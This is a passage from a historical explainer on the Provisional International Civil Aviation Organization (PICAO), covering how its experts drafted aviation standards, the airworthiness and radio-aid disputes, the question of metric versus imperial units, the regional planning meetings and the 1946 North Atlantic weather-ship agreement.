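| D | Air traffic control practices | D |
| E | Licensing of operating and mechanical personnel | E |
| F | Log books | C |
| G | Airworthiness | B |
| H | Registration and identification marks | A |
| I | Weather services | G |
| J | Maps and charts | F |
| K | Customs procedures and manifests | H |
| L | Search and rescue, and accident investigation | None |

ICAN could amend its existing annexes, but it needed a new treaty to add one. Its members signed a protocol in Brussels on 1 June 1935 to add a ninth annex, on radio, but governments never ratified it, so the annex never took effect.

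A match in the table means only that both organizations had rules on the subject. ICAO describes the Chicago drafts as an expansion of ICAN's rules, with new provisions that came from wartime flying. The drafts were also much longer, at 188 pages. In February 1940 the Paris Convention and all its annexes filled 156 pages in three languages, or about 50 pages per language.

ICAN's members began studying the drafts before PICAO existed. Roper called ICAN's expert groups together in Paris, where they went through the Chicago texts between 9 April and 5 May 1945 to see what they should change in their own annexes. Governments that belonged to both bodies therefore probably came to Montreal with a clearer idea of what they wanted than most of the others.

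The Chicago delegates ran out of time to write a draft on aircraft operations, which covers how an airline runs its flights, so PICAO's experts had to write one themselves. According to ICAO, they used drafts from the British and American governments, other governments' comments on the American draft, a study of it by the International Air Transport Association (the airlines' trade body), and notes from the secretariat. Other governments were therefore mostly reacting to British and American proposals, and the airlines commented in writing on rules they would have to follow.

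### From comments to recommendations

Governments had six months between the end of the Chicago Conference and the start of PICAO to study the drafts and propose changes. According to ICAO, the experts worked from these proposals when they began meeting in September and October 1945.

Each group of experts, known as a Technical Division, covered one field. Member states sent specialists, interested organizations sent observers, and the secretariat assisted the divisions. The fields did not match the lettered drafts exactly. According to ICAO's *Annex 8*, for example, the Airworthiness Division also wrote the recommendations on registration marks, a subject that had its own draft at Chicago.

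The Divisions did not sit permanently. ICAO gives dates for four of them:

| Division | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel licensing | 15 to 23 January 1946 | 7 to 25 January 1947 |
| Facilitation (customs, immigration and health) | 24 January to 2 February 1946 | June 1948 |
| Operations | 29 January to 11 April 1946 | 25 February to 11 April 1947 |
| Airworthiness | 18 March to 13 April 1946 | 20 February to 15 March 1947 |

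Some of the first sessions were very short. The licensing experts took nine days, according to ICAO. The Airworthiness Division held eight meetings in almost four weeks, though its members may have done much of their work in smaller groups. The Operations Division needed 21 meetings over ten weeks, probably in part because it had no Chicago draft to revise.

When a Division had finished, one of the Interim Council's committees reviewed its report and submitted it to the Council for approval. The Air Transport Committee took the report on customs, immigration and health, and the Air Navigation Committee took the reports on flying. The New Zealand Delegation writes that PICAO sent the recommendations to member states as soon as the Council had approved the final reports.

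These last steps could be quick. The Airworthiness Division finished on 13 April 1946, and the delegation's report on the Assembly, which closed on 7 June, lists airworthiness among the subjects on which states had received recommendations. If that list describes the position at the Assembly, the committee and the Council dealt with one of the most technical texts in less than eight weeks.

The speed somewhat disadvantaged governments that had no expert at the Division's meetings. They could comment on the Chicago draft but might have little or no time to study the Division's new version before the Council approved it. The Assembly evidently saw this as a problem, because it asked the Council to give every member reasonable time to study final reports before acting on them.

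### The Air Navigation Committee

The Divisions began as sub-committees of the Air Navigation Committee, which was supposed to prepare the annexes itself. But its members lacked the knowledge to do this, according to Sheffy's (1957) master's thesis in law at McGill University, *The Air Navigation Commission of the International Civil Aviation Organization*.

The Interim Agreement did not require the states' representatives on the Committee to have technical qualifications. About 18 representatives usually sat on it. Each government decided how long its representative would serve, and the Council chose only the chairman.

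The Divisions therefore took over the research and drafting, and the Committee came to act mainly as their coordinator. The Council's rules of December 1945 reflected this by defining a Division as a technical committee of the Council itself. Either the Committee or the Council could direct a Division, and a Division could also take up work on its own initiative.

Sheffy criticizes the Committee for following a "doctrine of inviolability", under which it was very reluctant to change what the experts had written. In 1948 its members described their powers as "rarely creative". They thought their job was to keep the Divisions' agendas realistic, reconcile national views and prevent two Divisions from doing the same work. If the Committee disagreed with a report, it could return it to the Division, pass it to the Council with a note of the disagreement, or put off a decision. It left redrafting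 to the secretariat, and if a redraft departed from what the experts had intended, the Committee preferred to act on the original.

This caution made sense for people who could not judge the engineering themselves. It also meant that nobody between the experts and the Council could settle a technical disagreement. A disputed point could go back to the Division, but the three Divisions in the table that met again before ICAO took over did so at least ten months later.

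The Committee was also constantly behind schedule. Under the December 1945 rules, its agenda could include items from the Divisions, the regional meetings, any member state, the Council, the Assembly, the President and the Secretary General, and it had no way of filtering them. Sheffy also blames the Committee's size. The open agenda seems the more important cause, since even a smaller committee would have struggled with requests from so many sources.

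Most of the documents that Sheffy cites on the Committee's conduct date from 1947 to 1949, and much of this evidence concerns the period of more than a year when the Committee kept working after ICAO replaced PICAO. The points about membership and the agenda apply directly to PICAO, because they rest on the Interim Agreement and the 1945 rules. The evidence that the Committee deferred to the Divisions is weaker for 1945 and 1946, but the same membership rules were in force then, and its members were probably no bolder when they had less experience.

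Despite these criticisms, Sheffy concludes that the Committee "more than justified its existence". It helped bring several important annexes to adoption and worked out, by trial and error, many of the practices that its successor kept. Sheffy considers the Committee's lack of confidence justified and partly blames the Council, whose members often criticized the Committee but did little to help it.

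In 1948, ICAO's Assembly decided to replace the Committee with the Air Navigation Commission, as the Chicago Convention required, although some Council members wanted to keep it or a version of it. The Commission was to have twelve members with suitable qualifications and experience in aeronautics, but up to the time of Sheffy's thesis it had never had more than nine. This was partly because the Assembly had at first told the Council to choose only people nominated by states with Council seats.

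### Customs, immigration and health

PICAO's text on border formalities, for which the dates are unusually complete, took a different route from the flying rules. The Interim Council first gave the subject to a customs sub-committee under the Air Navigation Committee. On 21 November 1945, according to ICAO, the sub-committee moved to the Air Transport Committee and took the broader name "Facilitation of International Air Transport". Nine days later the Council renamed all the technical sub-committees Divisions.

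The Facilitation Division met in Montreal on 24 January 1946 and produced a text by 2 February, the last day of its session. The division aimed to simplify customs, immigration and public health procedures for international flights and make them more alike.

On 2 March the Interim Council sent the text to member states and asked for their views within 60 days, by 1 May. The Council had not yet approved a final version, so governments could comment on the experts' text before it became a recommendation. None of the sources explains why this text had a separate round of comments. A likely reason is that aviation officials could not speak for the customs, immigration and health departments that would have to change their procedures.

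Some governments had still not replied when the Assembly opened on 21 May. In Resolution VI, the Assembly told them to comment as soon as possible and by 15 June at the latest. The new deadline was about six weeks after the original one, but only eight days after the Assembly closed. The Assembly probably chose the date to suit the Council, whose next session opened on 17 June. New Zealand's government approved of most of the recommendations and wanted only a few changes.

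The Assembly then planned two versions of the text. The first would be advisory, like PICAO's other recommendations. The Council would take account of the comments, consult the Division again if necessary, and send states a final document as soon as possible. The second would be a draft binding agreement. The Council would send it to states for another round of comments, with a reasonable time limit, and revise it before the next Assembly.

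With two versions, governments could start simplifying their procedures without waiting for a treaty. The Assembly took the same approach to passports, visas and health regulations. It asked the Council to discuss further simplification with the international bodies responsible for these subjects, but said the discussions must not delay the recommendations.

The plan for a binding version depended on a second Assembly, which PICAO never held. ICAO adopted rules on the subject as an ordinary annex on 25 March 1949, more than three years after the experts finished their first text. The Division had met again in Geneva by then, and according to ICAO's *Standards and Recommended Practices*, the annex drew on the work of both sessions.

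### The dispute over minimum airworthiness

Governments found it harder to agree on airworthiness, where they had to decide how safe an aircraft must be. The FAA says that in the autumn of 1945 some countries wanted lower minimum requirements than those of the United States. It does not name these countries or say which requirements they objected to.

The Chicago draft was in some respects stricter than American law. Edward Warner warned in *International Airworthiness Standards*, a paper he wrote immediately after returning from the conference, that American rules might have to change a great deal if governments adopted the draft. It required an operating manual for every type of aircraft, while American rules required one only for transport aircraft. It also had more requirements on how an aircraft should handle in flight. Most importantly, it doubled the rate at which a transport aircraft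 had to be able to climb with one engine stopped, from about 100 to 200 feet a minute.

The climb requirement protects an aircraft that loses an engine soon after take-off and still has to clear the hills or buildings ahead. In one minute at 120 miles an hour, an aircraft covers two miles, over which it would climb about 100 feet under the American rule and about 200 feet under the Chicago draft.

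A stricter climb rule can be expensive for airlines. Heavier aircraft climb more slowly, so an airline can often comply by carrying fewer passengers or less cargo, but an underpowered aircraft may then carry too little to be worth flying. Countries whose airlines flew older or less powerful aircraft therefore had a commercial reason to want a low minimum. The United States, with its strong aircraft industry, could more easily accept a high one. A high minimum would also better protect people on the ground and in the air. The level chosen would also determine which foreign certificates a state had to recognize under the Chicago Convention.

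Many American aircraft could not meet the new requirements either, so this was not simply a dispute between a strict United States and more lenient countries. In February 1948 the US Civil Aeronautics Board postponed its own performance rules until 1954 for aircraft types certificated before July 1942, because it had realized that the rules would ground most of the aircraft then in service. ICAO based its proposed standards largely on one set of these American rules, and almost none of the aircraft then flying international routes could meet the proposed standards in full.

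The Chicago Convention made this problem less urgent. Under Article 41, an airworthiness standard would not apply to a type of aircraft if the manufacturer submitted its prototype for certification before the standard was adopted or within three years afterwards. But governments still had to agree on what types submitted later should be able to do.

PICAO could issue airworthiness recommendations in 1946 without settling the dispute, because a recommendation did not force any government to ground an aircraft. Member states and the secretariat then studied the text intensively for ten months. At its second session, in February and March 1947, the Airworthiness Division thoroughly reviewed, amended, expanded and clarified the text. These changes suggest that the first version was far from finished, although it was useful as a text for governments to test and criticize.

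The disagreement over performance rules continued after PICAO ended. *The International Civil Aviation Organization Requirements* (1951), a review in an engineering journal, describes these rules as a relatively small but "highly controversial" part of the airworthiness and operations texts. ICAO adopted an airworthiness annex in 1949, but after the Division's fourth session, in 1951, ICAO's Council found that there was still no agreement on performance standards. According to the annex's foreword, the Council asked member states not to certify aircraft in the category that depended on those standards.

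### Too many meetings

The four Divisions in the table held their first sessions between mid-January and mid-April 1946, and the first regional meeting opened in Dublin on 4 March. The airworthiness and operations sessions overlapped for more than three weeks. The overlap may have been deliberate, since both groups dealt with aircraft performance, but it was awkward for a country with only one specialist in the subject.

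Because of this schedule, the Assembly asked in Resolution XXIV for drafts to be available 90 days before each Division met. It accepted that PICAO had needed to hold its first meetings close together to produce recommendations early, but decided that in future states should have ample time to prepare their views. It passed a similar resolution on regional meetings, which it thought would have been more useful if states had had more time to prepare for them and study the results.

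The 90-day period was only a suggested norm, but following it would have changed PICAO's first year considerably. The Interim Council first met on 15 August 1945, so no Division could have met to discuss a new PICAO draft before 13 November. The experts began in September and October, using the Chicago drafts that governments already had. The Assembly also had good reason to think that governments needed more time, since some had failed to reply about the customs text within 60 days.

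The Divisions' second sessions were better spaced in that the licensing, operations and airworthiness experts each had between ten and twelve months to study the results of their first. Resolution XXIV may have contributed to this, though governments also needed time to try out the recommendations. The second sessions were still close together, with all three held between January and April 1947 and airworthiness and operations overlapping again. The Operations Division finished on 11 April, a week after ICAO replaced PICAO.

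## How did it choose between rival radio systems and units of measurement?

A government could apply most of PICAO's recommendations alone and in its own time. Radio aids were harder to standardize because an aircraft needs a receiver that matches the transmitter on the ground. Governments therefore had to agree on particular systems, and manufacturers backed each one. In November 1946, after seven weeks of demonstrations in Britain, the United States and Canada, PICAO's radio experts recommended American systems for landing and short-range navigation. PICAO made less progress that year on whether pilots should measure height in metres or feet.

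### What the aids do, and why they have to match

M. G. Scroggie surveyed radio aids for aircraft in the British radio magazine Wireless World (1946) while the delegates were still travelling between demonstrations. These aids have to keep a pilot on the intended track and show the aircraft's position. Near a busy airport, they help controllers keep arriving aircraft apart until each can land. When the pilot cannot see the runway, they then have to guide the aircraft to it, lined up with it and at the right height.

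By 1946 engineers had developed more systems than anyone needed. BOAC, the British long-distance airline, had some 17 different aerials on its aircraft. The Earl of Selkirk told the House of Lords on 1 April 1947 that airliners in Europe had to carry about twelve radio sets (Hansard, 1947). Each set added weight that the airline could otherwise have used for passengers or cargo, and the crew had to learn to work it. Scroggie thought a few sets that could partly replace each other were a better compromise than a single set for everything, because one fault in a single set would leave the pilot with nothing.

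Earl Howe cited a newspaper report to show the Lords what could go wrong. An aircraft from Brussels could not land at Northolt, near London, because of the weather. The landing beam at Croydon was out of order, and when the aircraft returned to Northolt, the beam there was out of order too. Conditions at Manston were also too bad, so the pilot went back to Brussels, where the weather was poor as well, and landed with the help of a radio range. The pilot could do this only because the aircraft, apparently one of BOAC's, carried American equipment that matched the Brussels beacon.

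### The three systems the experts chose

The instrument landing system (ILS) marks out a path to the runway with radio beams. *Development of the civil aeronautics authority instrument landing system at Indianapolis* (1940) describes an early version with four parts for each direction of landing. A localizer guided the pilot left and right, a glide path guided the descent, and two marker beacons showed how far the aircraft had come. In the wartime military version, the pilot watched two needles on one dial. If the needles crossed below and to the left of the centre, the aircraft was too high and too far right.

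The very high frequency omnidirectional range (VOR) gives an aircraft's bearing from a beacon. Scroggie describes an experimental model that sent out two signals of 60 cycles a second. One was the same in all directions. The other came from an aerial that rotated 60 times a second, so its peak reached each direction at a different moment. The receiver measured how far the second signal lagged behind the first. If the two were in step due north of the beacon, an aircraft due east would receive the second signal a quarter of a cycle (1/240 of a second) late, and the dial would read 90 degrees.

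Distance-measuring equipment (DME) on an aircraft sends a radio pulse to a beacon and calculates the distance from the time the beacon's reply takes to arrive. Radio waves travel at 186,000 miles a second, so the round trip to a beacon 50 miles away takes a little over half a thousandth of a second. A distance and a bearing from a single site are together enough to fix the aircraft's position.

### The rivals

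Scroggie and the speakers in the Lords described the main competitors:

| System | Purpose | How it works | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILS (American) | Landing | Beams mark the path to the runway | The pilot reads a dial | Every aircraft needs a receiver |
| Ground Controlled Approach, GCA (American) | Landing | A controller follows the aircraft on radar and talks the pilot down | The aircraft needs only a voice radio | Needs trained ground crews and a shared language |
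| Beam Approach Beacon System, BABS (British) | Landing | A radar beacon gives direction and distance | Continuous distance readings | No guidance on height |
| VOR with DME (American) | Navigation | One site gives bearing and distance | Simple readings for the pilot | Short range at low altitude |
| Gee (British) | Navigation | The receiver compares pulses from several stations | Large wartime stocks | Someone has to interpret a screen |
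| Decca (British) | Navigation | The receiver compares continuous signals from several stations | Accurate, with good range at low altitude | Readings become ambiguous after an interruption |

Gee and Decca measure the difference between an aircraft's distances from two fixed stations, not its bearing. All the points with the same difference lie on a curve called a hyperbola. A second pair of stations gives a second curve, and the aircraft is where the two cross. A navigator needs a map with these curves printed on it, whereas a pilot can follow a VOR bearing directly.

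This difference mattered because, by Scroggie's account, engineers now generally accepted that a civil pilot needed an easily read meter. That counted against Gee as it stood in 1946, but less against Decca, which already gave continuous readings on dials. Decca's engineers were testing a device to convert these readings into distance from a chosen track. Scroggie thought Decca had much in its favour if this device and a cure for its ambiguous readings both worked.

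The choice of landing aid also affected who paid. GCA cost an airline almost nothing in equipment because the expensive radar stayed on the ground, which appealed to private owners. Lord Nathan, the British Minister of Civil Aviation, had watched a controller at Prestwick talk down a pilot who had never heard of the system. But GCA needed skilled crews, and Britain was still training its first civil crew. Lord Cherwell objected that pilots would have to learn the languages of foreign airfields, or the staff there would have to learn the pilots' languages. Williams (1947), in *A survey of continuous-wave short-distance navigation and landing aids for aircraft*, preferred aids that pilots could use by themselves, because aids that depend on ground staff become overloaded in heavy traffic.

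None of these systems could reliably land an aircraft in thick fog. ILS was meant only to bring a pilot low enough to see the runway lights. Cherwell pointed out how hard it was to measure height to within a couple of feet by radio, which requires timing an echo to about four billionths of a second. He wanted airports to burn fuel beside the runway to clear the fog, as the Royal Air Force had done in the war. Any aircraft could land that way whatever radio it carried, so governments would not have had to agree on equipment. Nathan put the system's running cost at Manston between £1,050 and £3,650 an hour.

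### The demonstrations and the Montreal meeting

The Interim Council created a Special Radio Technical Division to help member states coordinate their research on radio aids, and the Interim Assembly endorsed this in June 1946. Unlike the other Technical Divisions, which mostly revised the Chicago drafts, it had to look at equipment that was still under development.

According to the *Report of the Cot Division* (1948), a notice from the Royal Institute of Navigation in Britain, the demonstrations ran in Britain from 9 to 26 September, in the United States from 7 to 26 October and in Canada on 28 and 29 October. The Division then met in Montreal from 30 October to 23 November. The British government published an 80-page guide to its demonstrations, with details of about fifty systems and accessories. A forum post by yellowaster, in *PICAO expo, mid-September 1946*, places an exhibition for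 the delegates at Defford, an airfield used for radar research, from 11 to 23 September. The post is a weak source, but its dates fall within those of the British demonstrations.

Britain had already been showing its equipment to possible customers. *The World Sees Radar*, a New Zealand newspaper report from early 1946 archived on Papers Past, describes a demonstration of wartime radio and radar systems to representatives of 21 countries. Decca already had a large contract to equip France and its colonies.

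The main American demonstrations took place from 10 to 23 October at the Indianapolis research station of the Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA), which ran American airways and was a forerunner of the FAA. Kraus, in *The First Federal Civil Aviation R&D Facility*, an FAA history, counts 140 visitors from 28 nations. The FAA's page on PICAO gives 60 foreign countries, but only 54 countries, including observers, had attended the Interim Assembly, so 28 is much more plausible. According to Kraus, the CAA hoped to persuade PICAO to adopt American aids as the world standard. On 23 November the Division recommended ILS and VOR with DME.

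Warner, the Council's President, said that a uniform system would simplify crew training and greatly reduce costs for airlines and governments. This is a strong argument for a single standard, but it would have supported a British one equally well.

### Evidence or influence?

The FAA writes that the Indianapolis demonstrations "helped influence the decision". They probably did, since delegates could see the equipment work and question the engineers. But a demonstration by the developer is weaker evidence than a trial in which independent observers test all the rival systems on the same routes in the same weather. Neither the American nor the British accounts describe such a trial.

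The technical case for ILS looks fairly strong. It guided the pilot in both direction and height, which BABS did not, and it avoided GCA's language problem. Britain also accepted it despite having its own landing aids. Nathan told the Lords that Britain would install ILS when enough equipment was available, and the *Report of the Cot Division* describes British reservations as concerning "matters of detail". But Britain may have had little choice if its airlines wanted to land at American airports that were going to use ILS anyway.

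The evidence for VOR was thinner. The experts had good reasons to like a beacon that gave every pilot a simple bearing, but in 1946 they could not have known how well it would work in regular service around the world. More than three years later, governments were still waiting for complete results from its performance trials.

The United States also promoted its equipment outside the meetings. The CAA sent technical missions to Turkey, Colombia, Peru, Venezuela, Chile, Mexico and Brazil to prepare the way for American navigation aids. All of these countries except Venezuela had seats on the Interim Council, which would have to approve any recommendation. The FAA does not date the missions or say how these countries' experts voted, so the effect on the Montreal meeting is unclear. American influence probably mattered more for VOR than for ILS, because VOR had a serious British rival in Decca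 and there was less evidence to support it.

### What followed

The FAA describes the outcome as a recommendation of "world standards", which suggests more authority than it had in 1946. The *Report of the Cot Division* notes that the Interim Council had not adopted the Division's report, so the report was not a formal act of the organization.

Britain meanwhile went on building its own network. In April 1947 it had military versions of ILS at only two civil aerodromes and did not expect more equipment for some time. It planned to expand Standard Beam Approach, an older system that gave direction but not height, from eleven aerodromes to forty. It was also keeping three chains of Gee stations, adding one in Scotland and offering to help extend Gee in Europe. These were reasonable stopgaps, since aircraft still had to land, but every new installation made a later change more expensive.

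Governments had not settled the details of DME either. Howe had heard that Britain and the United States disagreed about its wavelength, which Nathan did not confirm or deny. Nathan warned that civil aviation might not get all the radio frequencies it needed at a forthcoming telecommunications conference, where it would compete with other users.

ICAO adopted a standard for VOR in 1949. According to Hansard (1950), it gave member states until 1 March 1950 to object, an unusually long time, so that they could study the results of the trials. When the results were still incomplete, Britain asked for a postponement but found no support. Britain formally disapproved of the standard, which took effect anyway because a majority had not objected.

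The dispute returned in 1959, when a special ICAO meeting recommended VOR with a version of DME. Hansard (1959) records that Britain withdrew its proposal for Decca in protest. It also records a question to the government in which a member of the Lords complained that the decision would increase American sales at the expense of better British equipment. According to Time's *Which Way to the Airport?*, the problem should have been purely technical, but commercial competition and national pride had confused it.

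ICAO's Council approved the American system on 8 April 1960 by fourteen votes to seven. *Pictorial Presentation* (1961), an article in a British engineering journal, attributed the decision to "political expediency rather than technical merit". The journal was hardly neutral and called it a black day for British aviation, but a third of the Council had voted against the system more than thirteen years after the Montreal recommendation. Even the United States had reopened the question in the 1950s. Time reported that the US navy and air force wanted to replace VOR and DME with Tacan, a military system that used the same radio band as DME but needed different instruments.

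### Metres and feet

The dispute over units was older. ICAN had adopted the metric system as its standard, but most states used other units in aviation. The Chicago Conference had asked for both metric and English units wherever making the metric system the main standard was impractical, and told PICAO to keep studying the problem. According to the New Zealand Delegation, metric countries continually pressed for everyone to adopt their units.

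In Resolution XXVII, the Interim Assembly noted that the units in PICAO's own recommendations did not fully match those from its regional meetings in Dublin and Paris. The Assembly thought it most urgent to agree on units for messages between aircraft and the ground, where a misunderstanding could quickly cause an accident.

A sudden change could cause accidents too. Most of the world's pilots, controllers, aircraft instruments and flight maps used non-metric units. The Assembly warned that immediately replacing the foot with the metre for height would create "an element of hazard". If a controller cleared a pilot to descend to 1,000 metres, for example, and the pilot descended to 1,000 feet out of habit, the aircraft would be at only 305 metres, perhaps below the hilltops.

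The Assembly therefore left the question to a special committee the Council had already created. The committee was to find out how much harm the mixture of units did, recommend the quickest way to agree on units for radio messages, and plan the steps and timing of a switch to metric units in case governments eventually chose to make it. This division was sensible because governments could study how to switch safely before they agreed to do so.

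Demonstrations like those at Indianapolis would not have helped much with units, because metres and feet measure height equally well. The dispute was about who should bear the cost and danger of changing. Units were also harder to change gradually than radio aids. An airport can run an old landing system beside a new one for years, but two pilots in the same airspace who measure height in different units can easily misjudge how far apart they are.

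ICAO's first Assembly recommended a common table of units in May 1947. The main table in ICAO's *Units of Measurement to be Used in Air and Ground Operations* includes metres, kilograms and degrees centigrade, but also nautical miles and knots, so it was not purely metric. ICAO also provided alternatives for states that used feet and pounds. It adopted the rules as Annex 5 in April 1948, and they applied from January 1949.

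The non-metric alternatives have lasted much longer than a transitional measure normally would, and pilots in most of the world still measure their height in feet. ICAO's *Annex 5* (2010) still has a chapter on ending the use of non-metric alternatives, and CAAM's *CAD 5* (2026), the Malaysian aviation authority's rule on units, gained a chapter on the same subject in July 2026.

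## What did it organize beyond writing standards?

PICAO also helped governments plan the services aircraft need along their routes, such as weather reports, radio stations, traffic control and rescue. It held five regional meetings for this purpose between March 1946 and February 1947. In September 1946, at a conference PICAO had called, nine governments signed an agreement to keep weather ships at 13 points in the North Atlantic. PICAO could not pay for such services, but it could study a problem, bring the interested governments together and coordinate what they agreed to provide.

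### Why planning went by region

During the war, armed forces set up many of the services that long-distance flying depended on. The US Army alone ran about 958 airports and air bases outside the continental United States, according to *Joint Support Arrangements for Air Navigation Facilities in International Civil Aviation* (Pandya, 1961), a law thesis that draws on ICAO's documents. After the war, the armed forces began to withdraw. Weather ships occupied between 17 and 21 positions in the North Atlantic in 1945, but only six in February 1946 and one on 15 May.

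Europe had different problems. According to ICAO, the region had no coherent network of navigation aids after the war, air traffic control procedures varied widely, and governments published too little about which facilities were working.

Worldwide standards could not solve these problems. A standard could specify how a weather station should report the wind, but not which government should put a station in the middle of the Atlantic. Flying conditions also varied by region. Controllers in Europe had to fit long-distance flights in with short local ones, which was hardly a concern over the ocean.

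In the autumn of 1945 PICAO therefore set up ten air navigation regions: North Atlantic, European-Mediterranean, Middle East, Caribbean, South East Asia, South Atlantic, South Pacific, North Pacific, South American and African-Indian Ocean. According to ICAO's *1946*, PICAO deliberately let the regions overlap and did not try to cover the whole world. In the areas left out, it expected each country to look after the routes across its own territory.

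Four regions were urgent because they had military facilities that civil airlines could use but that would probably close soon. PICAO held its first four meetings for these regions, and then a fifth for the South Pacific:

| Region | Place | Date |
|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic | Dublin | 4 to 27 March 1946 |
| European-Mediterranean | Paris | 24 April to 15 May 1946 |
| Caribbean | Washington | August 1946 |
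| Middle East | Cairo | October 1946 |
| South Pacific | Melbourne | February 1947 |

Cuba would have been the ideal host for the Caribbean meeting, but it had not yet joined PICAO. For another regional meeting, the organization chose Cairo because many regular air routes crossed Egypt and the Egyptian authorities had experience with international flights. ICAO held the first meetings for the other five regions, ending with the African-Indian Ocean region in March 1949.

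A larger proportion of member states came to the regional meetings than to those in Montreal. Former enemy states could be useful there too, since airlines had to fly over or around them. The Interim Assembly let the Council invite them to attend without voting rights. If a country was under Allied military government, the invitation would go to the military authorities.

PICAO originally planned a permanent office in every region. By the time ICAO replaced it, PICAO had offices in Dublin, Paris and Cairo and a temporary mission in Melbourne. They kept headquarters in touch with member states on air navigation. ICAO soon decided that five offices at most would be more efficient and cheaper.

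### What the Dublin meeting produced

The Dublin meeting's five technical committees dealt with weather services, radio communications, traffic control, rescue, and aerodromes with their ground equipment. Two other committees planned a route manual and considered what form a regional office should take.

The delegates first needed to know how much traffic to plan for, so Britain gave the meeting an estimate of its own transatlantic services for 1946. According to Hansard (1946), a member of parliament later put the number at 14 and asked why none would stop at Prestwick in Scotland. The minister replied that the estimate was only meant to help the meeting judge the total volume of traffic.

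Governments also considered the interests of their own airports. Three days before the meeting, the Irish cabinet agreed that Shannon should become the European centre for exchanging weather data with the United States by radio (*Extract from the minutes of a meeting of the Cabinet*, Documents on Irish Foreign Policy, 1946).

The manual was the most practical result for pilots. Until then, no single PICAO publication had listed the radio aids, weather services, rescue facilities and aerodromes along an Atlantic crossing. The manual committee planned one that would also contain all the procedures specific to the region. It recommended a separate sheet for each aerodrome, with a chart of the approach on one side and a larger-scale chart of the landing area on the other. The technical committees wrote parts of the text, and PICAO was to prepare the finished manual, which became the first of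 a series.

The meeting also recommended services for specific places, including traffic control, radio and weather services in Iceland and a network of weather ships. These recommendations were harder to carry out than a general standard because someone had to pay for the services. Iceland told the meeting that it could not keep up its services without financial help, and the Norwegian and Danish delegates doubted that their governments could afford the extra weather stations proposed for the far north.

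Two months later the Interim Assembly reviewed the Dublin and Paris meetings. In Resolution III, which the New Zealand Delegation reprints, it called regional meetings "an essential function of PICAO" but found that states had had too little time for preparation and study to benefit fully from them. The dates support this finding, since Paris opened four weeks after Dublin closed, and the Council was still adopting Dublin's recommendations on Iceland on 9 May, during the Paris meeting.

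The Assembly asked for longer intervals between meetings, and at least eleven weeks passed between the end of the Paris meeting and the start of the one in Washington. The hurry was easier to justify for the North Atlantic, where the number of weather ships was falling every month, than for Europe, where a slightly later meeting would probably have done little harm.

### What the weather ships did

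Forecasters on both sides of the Atlantic drew weather charts every few hours, but their only reports from the ocean came from the lanes that merchant ships used. Johnson (1948), the director of Britain's Meteorological Office, explained in *Ocean Weather Ships* that a storm could form undetected in the large areas between those lanes. Merchant ships also reported conditions at the surface, while ICAO's *The North Atlantic Ocean Stations Agreement* notes that airliners needed to know about the air at 20,000 feet and above.

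A stationary ship could fill both gaps. The agreement of 25 September 1946, reprinted in the Belgian Chambre des Représentants' *Projet de loi portant approbation des actes internationaux suivants* (1950), required each ship to observe surface weather eight times a day. The ship also had to measure the winds higher up at least four times a day, normally by radar, and the temperature, humidity and pressure there at least twice a day. Each ship would serve as a radio beacon, listen for distress calls and carry a crew trained in rescue at sea.

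Better forecasts could save airlines money as well as lives. A pilot who does not know how strong the headwind will be has to carry extra fuel, which leaves less weight for passengers or cargo.

The rescue service soon saved lives. On 14 October 1947 the flying boat Bermuda Sky Queen was running out of fuel between Ireland and Newfoundland, with 69 people on board. The pilot landed beside an American weather ship, whose crew rescued everyone in seas ten metres high.

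### How governments shared the cost

At first the North Atlantic states assumed that each would run its own ships without financial help from the others. On 28 June 1946 the Interim Council decided that the states should discuss sharing the cost, in money or in kind. On 27 August PICAO invited 13 governments to a conference in London. It opened on 17 September, and eight days later nine of the governments signed an agreement. Britain had proposed a separate committee to coordinate the ships, but the conference gave this job to PICAO.

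The agreement divided the 13 positions, known as stations, as follows:

| Stations | Who would run them | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, D, E, F, G, H | United States | United States |
| B | United States; Canada could take on half | United States and Canada |
| I, J | United Kingdom | United Kingdom |
| K | Belgium and the Netherlands | Half each |
| L | France | France |
| M | Norway | Sweden 43%, United Kingdom 35%, Norway 22% |

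Ireland ran no ships and promised £5,000 a year instead. Portugal joined in January 1947, also with an annual payment.

The countries whose airlines flew the most were generally meant to contribute the most. According to a January 1947 newspaper report on Papers Past, the United States would operate about two-thirds of the flights. The United States took sole responsibility for seven stations, or 54 per cent of the total, and the main responsibility for an eighth station. But the agreement had no formula linking a country's share to its flights, and no procedure for regularly adjusting all the shares as traffic changed.

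Most governments contributed ships and crews instead of money. This probably made the agreement easier to accept, because they could use their own naval vessels and weather services and keep control of their spending. Even at station M, where three countries shared the cost, Sweden could meet part of its obligation by supplying half the meteorologists.

PICAO's role was modest. It coordinated the programme, received any cash contributions and decided which stations the money should support. It could move a station only if the governments responsible for it agreed. In a dispute it could only give advice.

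The agreement did give countries one strong incentive to maintain their stations. If a country abandoned a station without everyone's consent, and the Council could not get it running again within 90 days, the whole agreement would end. A government that withdrew a ship to save money therefore risked losing the other twelve stations too.

This clause never became legally binding because, as Pandya points out, the agreement technically never came into force. All the signatories had to accept it, and Belgium never completed its ratification. The Belgian government submitted the agreement to parliament in October 1950, more than three months after it was due to expire. Belgium and the others had put their ships to sea anyway.

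All 13 weather stations were supposed to be working by 1 July 1947. Britain's first ship was not ready to sail until August, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Weather Ships* (1947). Hansard's *Weather Ships North Atlantic* shows that by early 1948 seven stations were open, one of them only half the time. Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands had opened the stations they had promised, except the one Britain shared with Norway and Sweden. The United States had opened two of its seven. The full network was operating by 10 June 1949, almost two years late.

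Johnson, who had signed the agreement for Britain, praised the weather ships as proof that international machinery could achieve success "both speedy and effective". "Speedy" fairly describes the London conference but not what followed. "Effective" seems fair, since the governments eventually provided every station though they were not legally bound to do so.

The fixed shares caused more trouble than the missing ratification. Belgium complained that half a station was too much for a country whose airline, Sabena, made few transatlantic flights. A new agreement in 1949 reduced the network to ten stations and based the shares mainly on the number of scheduled flights. This let Belgium pay £26,000 a year instead of running a ship. In 1953 the United States decided to withdraw because it was contributing more than its airlines' share of the benefits, and the governments had to negotiate again.

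### The airport at Athens and the rule on paying

Greece asked PICAO for help with an international airport in the Athens area. The Interim Council set up a special committee, which gathered information from Greece and from the states whose airlines wanted to fly there. The committee studied past and proposed services through Athens, the other aerodromes in the area and the location of the main centres of air traffic. PICAO also asked about the World Bank's position on financing such projects.

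The request was still pending when the Assembly met in May 1946. In Resolution XX the Assembly approved of the Council's careful approach but decided not to pay for the airport from PICAO's general budget. The interested states would have to contribute, in cash or in kind, on terms they agreed among themselves. The Council then called a meeting of these states.

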